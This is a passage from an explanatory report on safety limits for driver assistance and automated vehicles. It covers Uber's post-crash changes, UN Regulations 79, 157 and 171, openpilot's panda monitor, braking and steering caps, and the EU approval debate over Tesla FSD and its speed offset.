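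Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The NTSB recommended that the state make companies apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications. As of November 2019, Arizona had not changed its requirements. Pennsylvania, by contrast, issued guidance in July 2018 that asked for a second person in the car, or extra training for a single operator, in tests above 25 mph (40 km/h). (California's current testing permits are a separate matter.)

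Only the operator, Vasquez, was convicted of a crime. In March 2019 Sheila Sullivan Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to Fortune (2019), but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. The plea agreement also allowed the offence to become a misdemeanour, according to Scripps News.

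### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m, compared with 28 m at 44 mph. Uber also changed the system and the way it supervised its operators:

- **Prediction:** The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
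- **Braking:** Uber removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard to soften a crash.
- **The Volvo's systems:** The collision warning and AEB stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command took priority.
- **Operators:** Two people rode in each car. A camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

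Uber fixed the technical conflict with the Volvo's AEB within nine months, so the conflict didn't require leaving the system off permanently. When Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on data from the crash, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber did this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail. Most of the improvement came from better prediction, since a car that starts braking that early doesn't need to brake very hard.

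Uber also told investigators that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But the company had tested the change on public roads only at speeds up to 25 mph, where a needless stop is much less dangerous to the car behind than it would be at 45 mph.

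## Limits on how hard the system may steer, brake and accelerate

Uber let its test car brake at up to 7 m/s² in an emergency. Adaptive cruise control in ordinary cars typically brakes at no more than about half that rate. Engineers choose low limits because the software will sometimes make mistakes, and a gentle mistake gives a supervising driver more time to correct it. But the limits also restrict the software when it is right, including when it brakes for a real obstacle.

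### What a cap on braking costs

The table compares braking capped at 3.5 m/s² with hard braking at 8 m/s², for a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). In the last two rows, the car brakes for something that isn't there, and its driver ends the braking after 1.5 seconds by pressing the accelerator. The driver behind also takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 m/s².

| | 3.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
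| Distance needed to stop, without reaction time | 129 m | 56 m |
| Speed after 56 m of braking | 81 km/h | 0 |
| Speed lost in the false braking | 19 km/h | 43 km/h |
| Gap the driver behind needs to avoid a collision | 6 m | 19 m |

A driver following 15 m behind, which is much too close but common, would avoid hitting the car if its braking were capped, but would hit it otherwise. However, the cap adds 73 m to the distance the car needs to stop for a real obstacle.

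AEB can recover most of that distance if the cap doesn't apply to it. Suppose the car in the table detects a stationary lorry 100 m ahead. If it braked at 3.5 m/s² the whole way, it would hit the lorry. It would stop in time if it braked at that rate for the first 78 m and AEB braked at 8 m/s² for the last 22 m. This arrangement makes sense because the evidence for a hazard usually gets better as the car approaches, so the system brakes hardest when it is least likely to be wrong.

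It fails if AEB doesn't recognise the hazard. In both BlueCruise crashes AEB was on and free to brake hard, but it never acted.

### UN Regulation 79 and the driver's second

For steering, the equivalent of braking rate is lateral acceleration, the sideways acceleration of a car as it turns. In a bend it equals v²/R, where v is the speed and R the radius of the bend. UN Regulation 79 limits it for systems that keep a car in its lane. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *ADR 90/01 consultation draft* reproduces a version of the text, which sets these limits for passenger cars:

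- The maker may not design the system for more than 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration.
- Lateral jerk may not exceed 5 m/s³ on average over any half second.
- The driver must be able to overpower the system with a force of no more than 50 newtons on the steering wheel, roughly what it takes to lift a 5 kg bag.

The limit on force matters because a power steering motor can be stronger than the driver.

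If a faulty system steered a car off a straight road as hard as these limits allow, the car would move one metre sideways in about 1.1 seconds. Without the jerk limit, it would take 0.8 seconds. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so the driver has only about a second before the car crosses the line. In the research that the Leeds team cited, people steering for themselves typically stayed at least 2.5 seconds away from crossing the line.

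A driver can respond within a second only if their hands are already on the wheel. The regulation requires the car to check for this. The car must show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel, add a sound within 30 seconds, and switch off the system's steering within 30 seconds of the sound starting. A driver could therefore spend most of a minute unable to respond in the time the other limits allow.

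### Tesla's trouble in tight bends

At 100 km/h, a cap of 3 m/s² rules out bends with a radius under 257 m. Most motorway bends are gentler, so drivers notice the cap mainly on country roads and slip roads.

In 2019 Tesla changed Autopilot in Europe to comply with the regulation. Tesla wrote in its release notes, quoted by Electrek, that a new limit on how far the steering wheel could turn "may reduce Autosteer's ability to complete sharp turns". It later warned owners by email that the car might not stay in its lane in curves and that drivers might have to act (Electrek, *Tesla is nerfing Autopilot for Model S/X in Europe*, 2019). According to Teslarati, Autopilot could shut off mid-bend and hand the steering back to the driver.

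A car is in danger if the system stops steering in a bend. If the bend needs 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the car drifts a metre towards the outside in 0.8 seconds. However, the regulation doesn't obviously require the system to stop steering at its limit. In the Australian draft's version, a system that reaches its limit as a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking must "continue to provide assistance" while it warns the driver. It may also exceed the cap slightly, reaching 3.3 m/s² for up to two seconds.

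AVERE, a European trade association for electric vehicles to which Tesla belonged, asked the UN's working party on automated vehicles to relax the cap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), its proposal would have allowed 4 m/s² at up to 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near-freezing temperatures. At 80 km/h, Autopilot could then have taken bends with a radius as small as 123 m, instead of 165 m. Britain suggested a narrower change that would let the system exceed the cap when it would otherwise fail to hold its lane, for example where a bend tightens (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2020).

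The European Commission, South Korea and Britain supported AVERE, while Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had concerns. The Dutch expert blamed the manufacturer's design choices for the problems in bends, and later argued that a higher cap could make drivers rely on the system too much and lose track of what it was doing. AVERE withdrew the proposal in 2021.

Reaction time gives little reason to prefer one limit to the other. If the steering failed in a bend at 4 m/s², the car would drift a metre in 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.8 at the lower limit, and few drivers would correct the drift in one case but not the other. The Dutch concern about overreliance is more serious, but it can support either limit. Drivers are more likely to stop watching the road if the system can steer through nearly every bend, but if it can't handle ordinary bends, it will surprise drivers who have already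 stopped watching.

### Five seconds to begin a lane change

The 2018 amendment in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) introduced rules for lane changes that the driver starts:

1. The driver switches on the indicator. The car stays on course for at least one second.
2. The car moves towards the next lane. Its front tyre must reach the lane marking between three and five seconds after the indicator came on.
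3. The car crosses the marking in less than another five seconds. Any lateral acceleration beyond what the bend itself requires must stay within 1 m/s².

The car must cancel the lane change if its tyre hasn't reached the lane marking after five seconds, or if the driver isn't holding the wheel at that point.

The UN/ECE regulation gives a car five seconds after signalling to begin crossing the line, and nearly five more to finish the lane change. The Drive's *Tesla Limits Autopilot In Europe Due To New UN/ECE Regulations* incorrectly reported that a Tesla had to complete the lane change within five seconds of signalling. The mistake is easy to make, because the car can spend up to four seconds drifting towards the line before the manoeuvre starts under the regulation.

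That drift probably explains what one owner, Peeters, described to Teslarati. When a car in the next lane wouldn't give way, his Model S swerved back to the centre of its own lane after five seconds. A human driver would keep signalling and wait for a gap. The time limit stops a car from changing lanes long after the driver has checked the mirror, but in dense traffic it makes the car start moves that it then has to abandon, which alarms people alongside more than ten seconds of signalling would.

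The later text in the Australian draft offers manufacturers an alternative. The driver signals, then confirms with another deliberate action, and the car has up to seven seconds to begin the manoeuvre. The confirmation shows that the driver still wants to make it, so the longer wait does little harm. Teslarati reported that AVERE had wanted 20 seconds.

The regulation also allowed assisted lane changes only on motorways, and only when the driver started them with the indicator, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Car industry piling on the pressure* (2023). Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which follows a route along motorways, had been taking exits without a request from the driver. In 2022 Tesla recalled the feature in markets that follow the UN rules and made drivers request each exit with the indicator stalk, as IoT World Today's *It's not the first time Tesla has had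 an issue* (2022) reported.

### How openpilot blocks its own commands

Comma.ai's openpilot applies similar limits, although no regulator set them. It replaces a car's built-in lane keeping and cruise control with a neural network that runs on a device behind the windscreen. Nobody can check in advance everything such a network might do, so comma.ai put the limits in a separate, much simpler program.

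That program runs on its own chip, called the panda, which sits between the device and the car's internal network, so every command has to pass through it. The program allows commands only after the driver has switched on cruise control, and it blocks them as soon as the driver brakes. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network. Developers can therefore experiment with the network as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

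The panda also blocks commands that are too strong. Comma.ai's *Safety* bases the limits on two international standards, ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control and ISO 11270 for lane keeping.

| Action | Limit in openpilot |
|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 m/s²; 1.5 m/s² in the settings for Toyotas |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s²; 4 m/s² in the settings for General Motors cars |
| Steering | At least 0.9 seconds at full command to move the car 1 m sideways |

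The General Motors figure is higher because a car going downhill may need a stronger braking command to slow at the intended rate. The software is still designed to keep the car's average braking over two seconds within 3.5 m/s². An error at the acceleration limit is relatively mild. If the car wrongly accelerated at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds before the driver braked, it would gain 11 km/h.

Limiting steering is harder, because doubling the speed quadruples the lateral acceleration produced by a given wheel angle. A fixed angle limit would be too loose on a motorway or too strict in a car park. *openpilot 0.9.9* reports that comma.ai redesigned the check for its Tesla version in 2025 to allow the same maximum lateral acceleration and jerk at every speed, and planned to extend this to other makes.

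The limit of 0.9 seconds is based on a driver who is ready to grab the wheel. But comma.ai accepts a camera that watches the driver's face instead of a check for hands on the wheel, so an attentive driver may still have both hands in their lap. The standard behind the limit also fits openpilot poorly, because openpilot relieves the driver of steering for long periods. ISO, which is revising the standard, describes lane keeping assistance as support for manual driving, not as a way to do that.

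Comma.ai runs automatic tests that cover every line of the panda's safety code and every supported car variant, according to *opendbc*, the software project that contains the code. These tests show that the code enforces its limits, but not that the limits are right. Because openpilot is open source, anyone can remove the limits. Comma.ai bans people who do so from its servers, but this is a much weaker sanction than a type-approval authority's power to keep a car off the market.

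The design rests on the principle, as comma.ai puts it, that at Level 2 "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is true only if the driver is watching, and the designers hold the driver responsible for what happens when the system does nothing. In San Antonio, BlueCruise took no action to avoid a stopped Honda, and the Honda's driver died.

Openpilot has a low cap on braking, so it depends on the car's own automatic emergency braking (AEB) to brake hard. On Teslas, AEB stays on while openpilot drives. On some other makes, comma.ai has warned that its experimental speed control switches AEB off, which leaves only the driver to brake harder than the cap allows.

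### When nobody is watching

A Level 3 system can't rely on a driver to brake harder than it does. UN Regulation 157, which covers these systems on motorways and similar roads, limited them to 60 km/h when it came into force in January 2021. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

The regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The car must brake as hard as it physically can if necessary, and it may also swerve when appropriate. Any braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, so the system can't use it routinely. If the person doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally slows at no more than 4 m/s², because there is no immediate danger and sudden braking could cause a crash behind it.

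One of the original requirements shows why a low cap would be unworkable here. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is more than

r/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where r is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes that the car starts to brake after 0.35 seconds and then slows at 6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 40 km/h slower, the system has to cope with a gap of just over 14 m. A car capped at 3.5 m/s² would need more than 21 m, and would hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 26 km/h.

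Regulators limited speed first and relaxed that limit later, which was cautious. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in 17 m, so its sensors need to recognise obstacles reliably only at short range. From 130 km/h, it needs 82 m to stop. A speed limit also reduces the harm from both false braking and missed hazards, whereas a cap on braking reduces the harm from false braking but increases the harm from missed hazards.

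The right cap depends on whether someone is watching. If the driver is attentive, a low cap gives them time to correct the system, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) can still brake hard. If nobody is watching, the same cap only makes it harder for the car to avoid a crash. The choice is more difficult when a system is designed for supervision but its driver has stopped supervising, as Uber's operator had. A higher cap might help such a driver with real hazards, but it would also make the system's errors more violent for an unprepared driver.

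### Monitors that check the traffic too

The panda is a simple example of a runtime monitor, a program that checks another program's commands while the car is driving and blocks the unsafe ones. It mainly checks how strong each command is. If the neural network steered gently towards a lorry, the panda would let the commands through because each one would be within the limits.

A more capable monitor also considers the surrounding traffic. Regulation 79 requires a check of this kind before an automated lane change. The car must not cross into the next lane if a vehicle approaching from behind would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay a second behind it. The smallest safe gap is

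S = 0.4·(w − v) + (w − v)²/(2 × 3) + v

where v is the car's speed and w the speed of the approaching vehicle, both in metres per second. The formula gives the other driver only 0.4 seconds to start braking, but the indicator will have been on for at least three seconds by then. For a car at 100 km/h and another approaching at 130 km/h, the gap comes to 43 m.

The assumptions in such formulas determine how cautious the car is. In 2017 Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the distance a car should keep from the vehicle in front in case that vehicle brakes suddenly. In a simplified form, for two vehicles at the same speed, it is

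d = v·t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2f)

where t is the system's reaction time, b the rate at which the car itself will brake and f the hardest braking expected of the vehicle in front. Take a speed of 30 m/s, a reaction time of half a second and a vehicle in front that might brake at 8 m/s². If the car can also brake at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of 15 m. If a cap limits it to 3.5 m/s², it needs 87 m, or almost three seconds. On a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the monitor would slow the car each time.

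Engineers could shorten the gap by assuming that vehicles in front never brake harder than 5 m/s². The capped car would then need a gap of only 54 m, but it would have no guarantee of stopping in time behind a driver who brakes as hard as possible. A fair test of a monitor therefore has to count both the crashes it prevents and how often it slows the car unnecessarily, because a monitor that kept the car parked would prevent every crash.

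When the panda blocks a command, it sends nothing in its place and leaves the driver to act. If nobody is supervising the car, the monitor needs a safer command ready to send, and sometimes that command will be to brake as hard as the tyres allow.

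## Europe's decision on Tesla's supervised driving system and speeding

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for use in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel in towns and on country roads as well as on motorways, and the car may turn and change lanes without their confirmation. They must still watch the road and remain responsible for everything the car does. Until November they could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Speeding became one of the main obstacles to the system's approval across the European Union.

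### What Regulation 171 leaves to the driver

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems as a whole, whereas Regulation 79 sets separate requirements for each steering function. Under the original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), only the driver is in charge of the vehicle, and the driver must be able to intervene at any time:

- If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system stops controlling the speed until the driver switches it back on.
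- If the driver accelerates harder than the system, it pauses its speed control and resumes afterwards.
- The driver can overpower the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons.

The system must not switch off AEB. If AEB brings the car to a stop, the system can't drive off again until the driver acts.

The regulation divides manoeuvres into three kinds, according to what the driver does.

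| Kind of manoeuvre | What the driver does | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it without a prompt | The car stays on course |
| Driver-confirmed | Agrees to the car's proposal | The car stays on course |
| System-initiated | Receives notice, at least 3 seconds ahead where possible | The car goes ahead |

The car may not start any of these manoeuvres while it is warning the driver to pay attention. A manoeuvre is a move that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, such as a lane change or a turn. Driving straight on at a traffic light doesn't count, so the regulation doesn't require the kind of confirmation that Tesla's 2020 feature did.

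The original version of UN Regulation No. 171 left the detailed rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. Amendments summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) added those rules and let cars omit the reminders to hold the wheel. The amendments came into force on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025).

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a further proposal to extend system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways and to periods when the driver's hands are off the wheel. It reports that Norway's representative warned this might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving, but that the UN working party sent the draft forward for a vote in June 2026. The RDW had already approved a car that initiated manoeuvres in both situations.

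### How long a driver may look away

Under the 2024 text, a car travelling above 10 km/h must respond within the times below when its driver looks away from the road.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over at once |
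| 18 seconds | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 m before the first warning and 500 m before it must begin stopping. The car must also prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with their hands off it, or after ten if it detects that the driver is watching the road.

These limits might not have helped the Ford driver in San Antonio, whose car restarted its count after a 0.2-second glance. Regulation 171 also allows a look as short as 0.2 seconds to count as paying attention again. Manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short glances but can choose their own, so the protection depends on how well they design it and how closely the approval authority checks it.

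UNECE also acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems can't directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. It adds that drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely the better it drives.

### Approving a system that breaks the rules

FSD did not meet Regulation 171, even in its amended form. In Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published case for approval, it asked for exemptions that would let the car:

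- start manoeuvres by itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, provided a camera can monitor the driver
- do the same on other roads
- start manoeuvres even if the driver seems inattentive or is receiving a warning
- exceed the usual limit of 3 m/s² on lateral acceleration
- in certain cases, exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

Tesla argued that rules written for predictable, step-by-step software don't suit a neural network that has learned from human driving. This may be true of some technical requirements, but it is a poor reason to let a car change lanes while its driver isn't paying attention. To support that request, Tesla reported that the car had warned the driver in the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. That is still almost 13 million, and if such warnings are rare, keeping the rule would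 rarely inconvenience anyone. A narrower exemption could cover cases where the car has to move over, such as when its lane ends.

The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised starts from Regulation 171 but depends on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) placed the approval under Regulation 171, while heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) pointed to Article 39. That article lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe and as clean as those rules require. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, describes the Dutch approval as the start of this procedure. FSD needed the procedure because it doesn't fully meet Regulation 171, and the features that needed exemptions are the ones that set it apart from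 most other driver assistance.

The procedure works as follows:

1. A national authority grants a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country.
2. Other member states may recognise the approval if they wish.
3. A committee of member states, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, votes on whether the European Commission should authorise it for the whole EU. The vote requires a weighted qualified majority.
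4. If the Commission authorises it, the Commission must also adapt the general rules. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer can use the technology.

Ford used this route before Tesla. Its BlueCruise system has an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways, according to the RDW. By October 2026, drivers could use FSD in eight European countries: the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Lithuania, Estonia, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Croatia (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*).

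The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects that the committee meets behind closed doors. In a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), it argues that a vote on one company's product amounts to a major policy decision, because new rules for everyone must follow. This objection is strong because the procedure makes sense for a new type of headlamp, but here it would settle how much of the driving a supervising driver can give up.

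### The evidence that FSD is as safe

The RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather, and made more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe, compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it, and had its own data experts check Tesla's statistics.

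In April the RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it said "at least as safe". The weaker claim is closer to the test in Article 39 and easier to believe. Neither claim means that FSD is safer than an attentive person driving a car with AEB. ETSC asked for evidence of such a benefit, citing the same American research that found no convincing sign that partial automation prevents crashes.

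Tesla's European data on FSD come from its engineering fleet, whose drivers test the system for a living and probably correct its mistakes sooner than ordinary owners would. Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles (1.28 million km) of this driving. Even if Tesla attributed every collision correctly, zero such collisions over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to one per 425,000 km.

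Driving by ordinary owners is better evidence. In June the RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It didn't define a relevant incident or say whether FSD was on the whole time. By the same calculation, the true rate of such incidents could be as high as one per 8 million km. Human drivers go much farther than that between fatal crashes, so the figure is reassuring about frequent problems but is almost no evidence about deaths.

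Tesla has much more data from North America, where owners drove almost 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025. Depending on the type of road, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But Tesla did not adjust for traffic, weather, darkness or the difficulty of the situation, and it warns that the comparison doesn't show cause and effect.

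An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose crashes are four times as common per mile in difficult conditions, whether a person or FSD is driving. Drivers do 40% of their manual miles in those conditions but only 10% of their FSD miles, because they prefer to take over when the driving gets hard. FSD would then have 41% fewer crashes per mile than manual driving, even though it prevented none.

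The European software differs from the American version, and the RDW warns against comparing them directly. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts who examined Tesla's methods for Reuters concluded that the company's study provides no evidence that FSD saves lives. ETSC asked whether the RDW had considered the American investigations of FSD, including the one into cars running red lights.

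The RDW may have better evidence than it has published, since it says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Traficom, which has examined the approval documents, views the system positively overall and says it often makes safer decisions than a human driver. So it is plausible that FSD is about as safe as other assistance systems when the driver supervises it properly. The public evidence doesn't show that FSD saves lives, or how well owners will supervise it after a year of use.

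For now, the RDW requires Tesla to report on the system monthly instead of yearly. Publishing those reports would help, especially if they compared the same owners on the same roads with FSD on and off.

### Taking over with hands off the wheel

The approval lets drivers remove their hands from the wheel, provided they can take hold of it again immediately. The RDW says sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are available. ETSC asked how the car determines that the hands are available, whether one free hand is enough, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone.

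Traficom's more basic concern is that a driver with their hands in their lap takes longer to correct a sudden error than one already holding the wheel, because they must first find the wheel, which the car may be turning at that moment. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. At 100 km/h, the car travels 14 m in each extra half second.

Even the steering limits in Regulation 79 leave a driver only about a second to correct a faulty system. Tesla asked for permission to exceed the equivalent limit in Regulation 171, although its data suggest that FSD rarely corners that hard. A driver who has to reach for the wheel would probably be too late to keep the car in its lane. Traficom says more generally that because the system sometimes reacts faster than a human can, the driver must anticipate its mistakes rather than wait to see them.

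Overtaking on Finnish country roads is a particular worry because bends and hills can hide oncoming traffic. If overtaking takes eight seconds and both the overtaking car and an oncoming car are travelling at 100 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by 444 m in that time. The cameras and the driver both need to see at least that far ahead before the car pulls out.

The case for hands-off driving is that a camera watching the driver's eyes is a better check than a sensor on the wheel. George McGee, for example, reportedly had a hand on the wheel at Key Largo while he was looking for his phone. But the Leeds experiment suggests that steering makes people look at the road, and that merely resting a hand on the wheel doesn't. With FSD, a camera has to replace the effect of steering by warning drivers after they look away. ETSC asked the RDW to publish evidence on how quickly hands-off drivers react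 to the system's errors, which would help settle whether a camera can do this.

### A setting for breaking the speed limit

In the United States, FSD has driving modes such as Sloth and Mad Max. The European version has two other functions that can take the car over the speed limit: Speed Offset, which lets the driver choose a margin above the limit, and Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts to the flow of traffic (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026).

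When the RDW approved FSD, the offset could be as much as 50% of the speed limit. The car didn't always drive that fast, because it still adapted to the situation. It also couldn't exceed a country's top speed limit, which is 120 km/h in Finland. Since 50% above 80 km/h is 120 km/h, that cap would restrict the offset only on Finnish roads with limits above 80 km/h.

The table gives stopping distances for a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

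| Speed limit | At the limit | 10% over | 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 15 m | 24 m |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 32 m | 52 m |
| 80 km/h | 57 m | 67 m | 113 m |

If a child steps out 28 m ahead of a car in a 50 km/h zone, a car travelling at the limit stops just in time. A car travelling at 55 km/h hits the child at about 27 km/h, and one travelling at 75 km/h hits the child at 66 km/h. Reducing the margin over the limit from 50% to 10% therefore removes most of the danger, but the remaining 5 km/h still matters in a town.

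According to Traficom, the offset gives drivers the flexibility they need when the system misreads a limit and would otherwise go too slowly. Tesla also defends the offset by saying that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster.

An offset is a crude solution to the problem of misread speed limits. It also applies when the car has read the sign correctly, and Traficom notes that it therefore allows deliberate speeding. A small offset hardly helps even when the car is wrong. If the car reads an 80 km/h limit as 50, a 10% offset lets it do only 55. Regulation 171 already allows better solutions. The driver can set a higher maximum speed for the road, and the car may let the driver reject a change in its maximum speed before it responds.

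The argument about traffic flow is stronger on a busy motorway than in a street with people crossing, where keeping pace with speeding traffic adds another speeding car. Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen moments in Europe when FSD was above the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it was going no faster than the median of the traffic around it. This shows that the car mostly keeps pace with other drivers, but not that their speed was safe.

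Other countries disagreed about what to allow. Claims Journal reported in June that an official at Sweden's transport administration understood that the country would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function, though the agency that casts the vote was still forming its position. Finland and Norway had also raised concerns. In October, Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reported speeding and other problems on Belgian roads.

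After talks with Tesla in September, Germany's transport ministry compromised by accepting speeds of up to 10% above the limit, because small excesses can sometimes help traffic flow, according to Nedelea. Afonso reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026) that the RDW approved the lower cap on 3 November at Tesla's request.

### Whether the offset is legal

In late September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions. ETSC published a position paper on them the same day.

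The wording of Regulation 171 supports ETSC's claim about the UN rules. Under the 2024 text, a system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the speed limit it has detected. The regulation also leaves regional and national laws on speed control in force, so complying with it would not excuse a breach of EU law.

Traficom treats the offset more leniently. It lists Contextual Max Speed among the ways FSD departs from current rules, but compares the offset to ordinary cruise control, which drivers can also set above the limit. The comparison is only partly right, because the 2024 text lets a driver choose a maximum speed above the limit but requires the system to drop to the new limit when it detects a lower one. A car set to 60 in a 50 km/h zone must therefore slow to 30 on entering a 30 km/h zone. With a standing offset, the car keeps speeding in each new zone without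 another decision by the driver.

Article 39 could in principle permit the offset despite the ban on default offsets, but Tesla's published list of exemptions includes the contextual function and not the offset. To get an exemption for it, Tesla would have to show that a car with the offset is at least as safe as one without it, which would be difficult given the stopping distances. The lower cap doesn't resolve the conflict, because the ban has no minimum and applies to a 10% offset as much as to a 50% one.

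### Should speeding require a foot on the accelerator?

A driver could deliberately exceed the speed limit in several ways, which differ in how much the driver has to do and what the car continues to do.

| How the car exceeds the limit | What ends it | Speed control still brakes for traffic? | Under the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver holds the accelerator | Lifting the foot | No | Allowed |
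| Driver sets a speed for the road | A lower limit, or the driver | Yes | Allowed, with a visual signal |
| Driver sets a standing offset | Changing the setting | Yes | Banned |
| Car matches the traffic | The car's own judgement | Yes | Tesla sought an exemption |

The regulation therefore requires the driver to make a new decision when the limit falls, but not to keep a foot on the accelerator. Removing both speed functions, as ETSC demands, would leave drivers with the first two methods in the table. Germany and the RDW accept that the car may exceed the limit by up to 10% without the driver pressing anything.

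If drivers had to keep pressing the accelerator to exceed the speed limit, speeding would take continuous effort and would end as soon as they eased off. After a crash, it would be clear that the driver, not the software, had chosen the speed. The requirement would also discourage the habitual speeding that worries Traficom, which expects drivers to use the offset often because speeding is already common in Finland.

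The main drawback is that pressing the accelerator under Regulation 171 would also suspend the system's braking, as it suspended the cruise control's braking at Key Largo. AEB would then be the only automatic braking left. The Leeds results also give little reason to expect that holding the pedal on an open road would keep a driver attentive. The rule is meant to make speeding a conscious choice, but it could make each instance of speeding more dangerous.

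Having the driver set a speed for each road seems better than relying on the accelerator or a standing offset. The driver has to act each time, the car can still slow for traffic, and the extra speed ends at the next lower limit. Drivers could still use the accelerator briefly, for example to finish overtaking. But some would set a high speed out of habit after every sign, much as they might have confirmed green lights without looking.

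Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to report the share of distance that drivers cover with a set speed above the detected limit, so the data could show how often this happens. The RDW could publish Tesla's figures from before and after it lowered the cap.

### A new name and a delayed vote

Tesla also agreed to change the system's name, which the German ministry considered misleading. The RDW has approved "Tesla Assisted Driving", which will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers. The new name describes the driver's role more accurately. It may not change behaviour much, since drivers learn what to expect mostly from using the car, and those who rarely have to intervene come to expect that they won't need to.

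The committee of member states was due to vote in October 2026, but disagreement over speeding delayed the vote. Germany now supports approval with the 10% cap, while Sweden and France were among the countries with concerns in October, according to Stan. As of 1 December, the committee could vote at its meeting on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

A vote in favour would make the approval valid throughout the EU, including in countries that have so far declined to recognise it. It would also require the Commission to start adapting the rules for other manufacturers. If the authorisation includes the speed offset, those manufacturers' cars could eventually have one too.

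## The United States brake pedal rule

Some American robotaxis have no steering wheel or brake pedal, unlike the Teslas that drivers in Europe may use with their hands off the wheel. Until July 2026, no company had federal permission to charge for rides in such a robotaxi, partly because of a sentence in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 135, which covers the brakes of cars and light trucks: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control."

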